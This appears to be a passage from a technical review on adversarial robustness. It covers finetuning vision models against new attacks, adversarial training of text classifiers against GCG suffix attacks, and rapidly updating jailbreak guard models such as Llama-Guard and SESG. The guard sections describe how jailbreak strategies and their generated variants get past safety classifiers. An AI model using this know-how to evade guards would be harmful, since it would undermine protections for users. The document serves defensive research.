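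Hua and colleagues tried RoLI with full finetuning and three of the less resource-intensive methods. Averaged over all four, it raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and PGD accuracy by 2.44 points. On CUB200, however, RoLI lowered PGD accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points with the three less resource-intensive methods. RoLI also takes longer because it needs two rounds of adversarial training. Training the final layer on unaltered images instead is faster but lowers PGD accuracy by 0.3 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256.

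For a defender facing a new attack, RoLI matters mainly when restarting from the pretrained weights, because this requires a new final layer and some protection for the pretrained features. A classifier already in use has a trained final layer, and its classes stay the same when the threat model changes.

Retraining only the final layer (linear probing) is unlikely to be enough against a new kind of attack, because it mostly preserves the robustness the network already has. The robust pretraining used a perturbation limit of 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing beat adapters (small trainable layers added to the network) 73.5% to 68.5% at that limit, but lost 30.9% to 36.3% at 8/255.

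*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more mixed results for robust pretraining. It compares 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, all finetuned against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. It also tests them on l1 and l2 attacks, unaltered images, and images with common defects such as noise and blur. Robust pretraining clearly works best when finetuning is short or limited to the final layer, but ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets gives the best results with 50 epochs of full finetuning.

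This partly conflicts with Hua and colleagues, who found robust pretraining better for full finetuning too. The larger study includes only five robustly pretrained networks, all trained on the thousand-class version of ImageNet, while some of the ordinary ones were trained on much more data. Its tests on unaltered and degraded images may also favour ordinary pretraining. The advantage of robust weights when finetuning is short agrees with Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 runs, in which the ordinary model gradually caught up as finetuning continued.

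### Small added modules

The usual way to finetune a large model cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha AB$$

A and B are narrow matrices, and α is a fixed scale. If W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 24,576, about 4% as many.

LoRA saves much less time in adversarial training than this figure suggests, because each attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time, and a backward pass takes one unit to compute the gradients that flow through the layers and another to compute the gradients of the weights. Ten attack steps then take 20 units with or without LoRA. The weight update takes three units with full finetuning and about two with LoRA, so the total falls only from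 23 to about 22. LoRA's larger savings are in memory and storage.

*Elytra* (2025) uses LoRA modules as security patches for vision transformers, and its adversarial finetuning experiments cover five types of attack. The defender trains a module to classify attacked images correctly and adds it to a finetuned model whose own weights stay frozen, so removing the patch recovers the previous model exactly. While the patch is active, it can change the output for any input, so the defender still has to test the patched model against earlier attacks.

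Other work places or shares LoRA modules differently. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) freezes the encoder, the part that turns an input into features, and puts LoRA only in the projection head that follows it. This keeps the trainable part very small, but it resembles linear probing, which failed in Hua and colleagues' experiments when it started from ordinary weights. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* shares LoRA modules between several adversarial training methods, which use different training procedures but allow the same changes to the input.

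The best place for the trainable weights may also depend on the data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) compared seven finetuning strategies on six datasets. Updating only the bias terms gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but training small modules in the attention layers worked better on Caltech256 and CUB200.

The clearest evidence on adapting pretrained vision models to several norms still comes from Croce and Hein and from Jiang and Singh, who finetuned all the weights on ImageNet.

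### Adversarial training of text classifiers

Howe and colleagues studied six text classification tasks. Two are standard tasks, detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Two involve choosing which of a pair of conversations shows the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. The last two are artificial, and involve checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer. The models come from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion, with adversarial training up to 7 billion).

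The attacks add a short string of text, usually meaningless, to the input. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose the string. Howe and colleagues measure the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this rate. A spam classifier with 99% clean accuracy and a 5% attack success rate has 94% robust accuracy. On the helpfulness task, where no model reached 75% clean accuracy, the same attack success rate would leave robust accuracy below 72%.

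After three epochs of ordinary finetuning on 20,000 examples, each model goes through rounds of adversarial training:

1. The program attacks 200 training texts, using the current model, and adds the results to a pool.
2. It draws 1,000 texts from the pool and from the unaltered training data. The attacked share rises from 20% in the first round to a maximum of 80% from the fourth.
3. It trains the model on these texts and saves a copy.

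Once the pool is larger than needed, the program favours attacked texts that are recent or have a high loss. This form of replay reuses stored texts that worked against earlier versions of the model instead of generating new attacks for every batch.

The attack also gets stronger during training, increasing from 8 search steps to 64. The smallest Pythia model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

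Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round takes more. A defender with a fixed amount of computation who expects only the attack used in training would therefore do better to train a smaller model for longer. Size alone was also an unreliable defence. Before adversarial training, a 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model was easier to attack on the spam task than one with 124 million parameters.

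Attackers can also increase their compute. At every model size in the study, doubling the compute for adversarial training meant that the attacker needed more compute to reach the same 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

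### Robustness to attacks outside the training

Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. Training against random strings helped much less. It reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less.

Howe and colleagues tested a change of threat model by training models against attacks that add text at the end of the input, then attacking them with text inserted 90% of the way through. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the added text came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any Pythia model. That test used only one training run per size, because the attack takes much more computation in that position.

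These classifiers needed new training when the same kind of text was moved to the start of an input, a change that seems minor to a human reader. The results also suggest a reason for defenders to pay for a larger model, since it may need fewer updates when attacks change slightly.

### Updating a safety classifier from a few attacks

Companies that offer language models often place a smaller classifier, called a guard or guardrail, in front of the main model to block harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input written to get a harmful answer despite such protections. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender could update a guard after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. A defender may have only examples of a jailbreak strategy, as in the few-image setting of CAD, rather than published code like that available for some image attacks.

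Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, each with Llama-Guard-2, a guard model with 8 billion weights, in front of it. For each strategy, the defender saw between one and 25 examples of successful attacks. Another language model then summarised the strategy behind an example and wrote similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers call this step proliferation and ran it 1,000 times per strategy.

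They finetuned the guard with LoRA for one epoch on about 6,000 jailbreaks (5,000 for one of the three models) and an equal number of harmless requests. They then adjusted its decision threshold so that the system refused as many requests in the training data as before.

With a single example of each strategy, the update reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants. If half of all attacks succeeded before the update, about 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed after it, respectively. The variants changed the disguise, such as the encoding, but kept the underlying strategy, so these results do not show how the guard would perform against an entirely new strategy.

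The generated examples account for much of the improvement. Across both test sets, the attack success rate was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of generated ones. Having many examples evidently helped even though some were poor imitations. Peng and colleagues also tried filters that match text patterns, which blocked familiar attacks well but did noticeably worse on the variants.

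Finetuning only minimally increased refusals of harmless requests. The harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to that dataset. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contains few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A guard could refuse more of these without any change in the measured refusal rate.

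The approach also depends on finding successful jailbreaks quickly. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can detect harmful answers after the system has sent them. They consider rapid updates inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause great damage. In continual adaptive robustness terms, even a short grace period is acceptable only if failures during it are tolerable.

### Guards that update repeatedly

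Later systems are designed to detect new attacks and update the guard continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) compares the features of each incoming prompt with those of familiar prompts using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary. An unusually distant prompt triggers a LoRA update. The study separately tests for forgetting by checking whether the updates harm performance on the original safe and unsafe prompts.

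*DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard on attacks from a second system that keeps developing new ones. The guard detects an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. That figure does not measure how often the guard blocks harmless inputs.

The most detailed account of repeated updates in a commercial product comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Their system, SESG, maintains a guard with 1.7 billion weights for the security company Sangfor. Each update starts from the version in use:

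$$v_{n+1} = \mathrm{Train}\big(v_n,\; \mathrm{Filter}_{v_n}(\mathrm{Validate}(\mathrm{Gen}(E_n)))\big)$$

v_n is the current guard and E_n is the evidence of a new failure, with at least 30 examples. Gen writes about 4,000 new training texts, half harmful and half harmless, and Validate checks their labels and variety. Filter then checks which way the current guard errs and adjusts the training set to compensate. For example, if the guard blocks almost everything written in an unfamiliar style, the training set needs more harmless texts in that style. This step has the same purpose as error-weighted sampling, but it balances labels instead of attacks.

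The harmless examples are often deliberately similar to the harmful ones. For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are all about gambling but make legitimate requests, such as asking for material that discourages it. They address false alarms on legitimate requests about the same subject, which might not show up with ordinary WildChat requests.

Ming and colleagues describe six rounds of updates, three for new jailbreak techniques and three for new categories of harmful content. The new categories change which inputs count as harmful, not how an attacker may disguise them, so they are not new threat models by the definition used for images. Both kinds of update can cause forgetting.

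Each adaptation took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. Ming and colleagues report that the updated guard outperformed fixed guards of up to 9 billion parameters on the six threats and kept its general screening ability. Several of these researchers work for Sangfor, and the results concern the company's own product.

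They also criticise triggers like AdaptiveGuard's, because a request in a new harmful category can look like ordinary traffic, so a detector of unusual inputs may never start the update. SESG therefore also relies on customer reports and on a search for clusters of messages whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. A person confirms each new threat before training begins.

### Continuing or restarting

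Hua et al., Howe et al. and Peng et al. do not compare continued finetuning with a restart at equal compute. Howe et al. continue with the same model in every round. Peng et al. train on all six strategies together, so they do not test a sequence of updates. Ming et al. continue from the version in use and highlight comparisons with fixed guards and one other adaptive method.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses both training from scratch and finetuning an l-infinity model to get certified robustness, where a proof covers every change within the limit. In most cases, both approaches give higher union accuracy than earlier multi-norm methods. The finetuning is designed to be quick, so the two are not compared at equal compute. The study also applies its approach to BERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment task.

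Compute is a weaker argument against restarting for guards that learn from stored examples than for image classifiers. Peng and colleagues' training set of about 12,000 texts takes roughly 375 weight updates at their batch size of 32. At the same rate, a list of 100 strategies would need about 6,250 updates, which is still a short run for a LoRA module. SESG's six rounds produced about 24,000 texts, and a restart could reuse all of them. Getting access to the guard's original training data may be harder. A defender who uses another company's guard can restart from the released weights, but may be unable to repeat the training that produced them.

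A restart takes more compute when the defender has to search for attacks against the current model, as Howe and colleagues do. Their GCG settings test 128 candidate changes per search step, so attacking 200 texts for eight steps each takes about 205,000 evaluations, compared with 1,000 texts in the training step that follows. The program can reuse some of the computation between candidates, but the search probably still accounts for most of the compute. A restart could use stored attacks instead, but these were optimised against earlier versions of the classifier and might be weaker against the restarted one.
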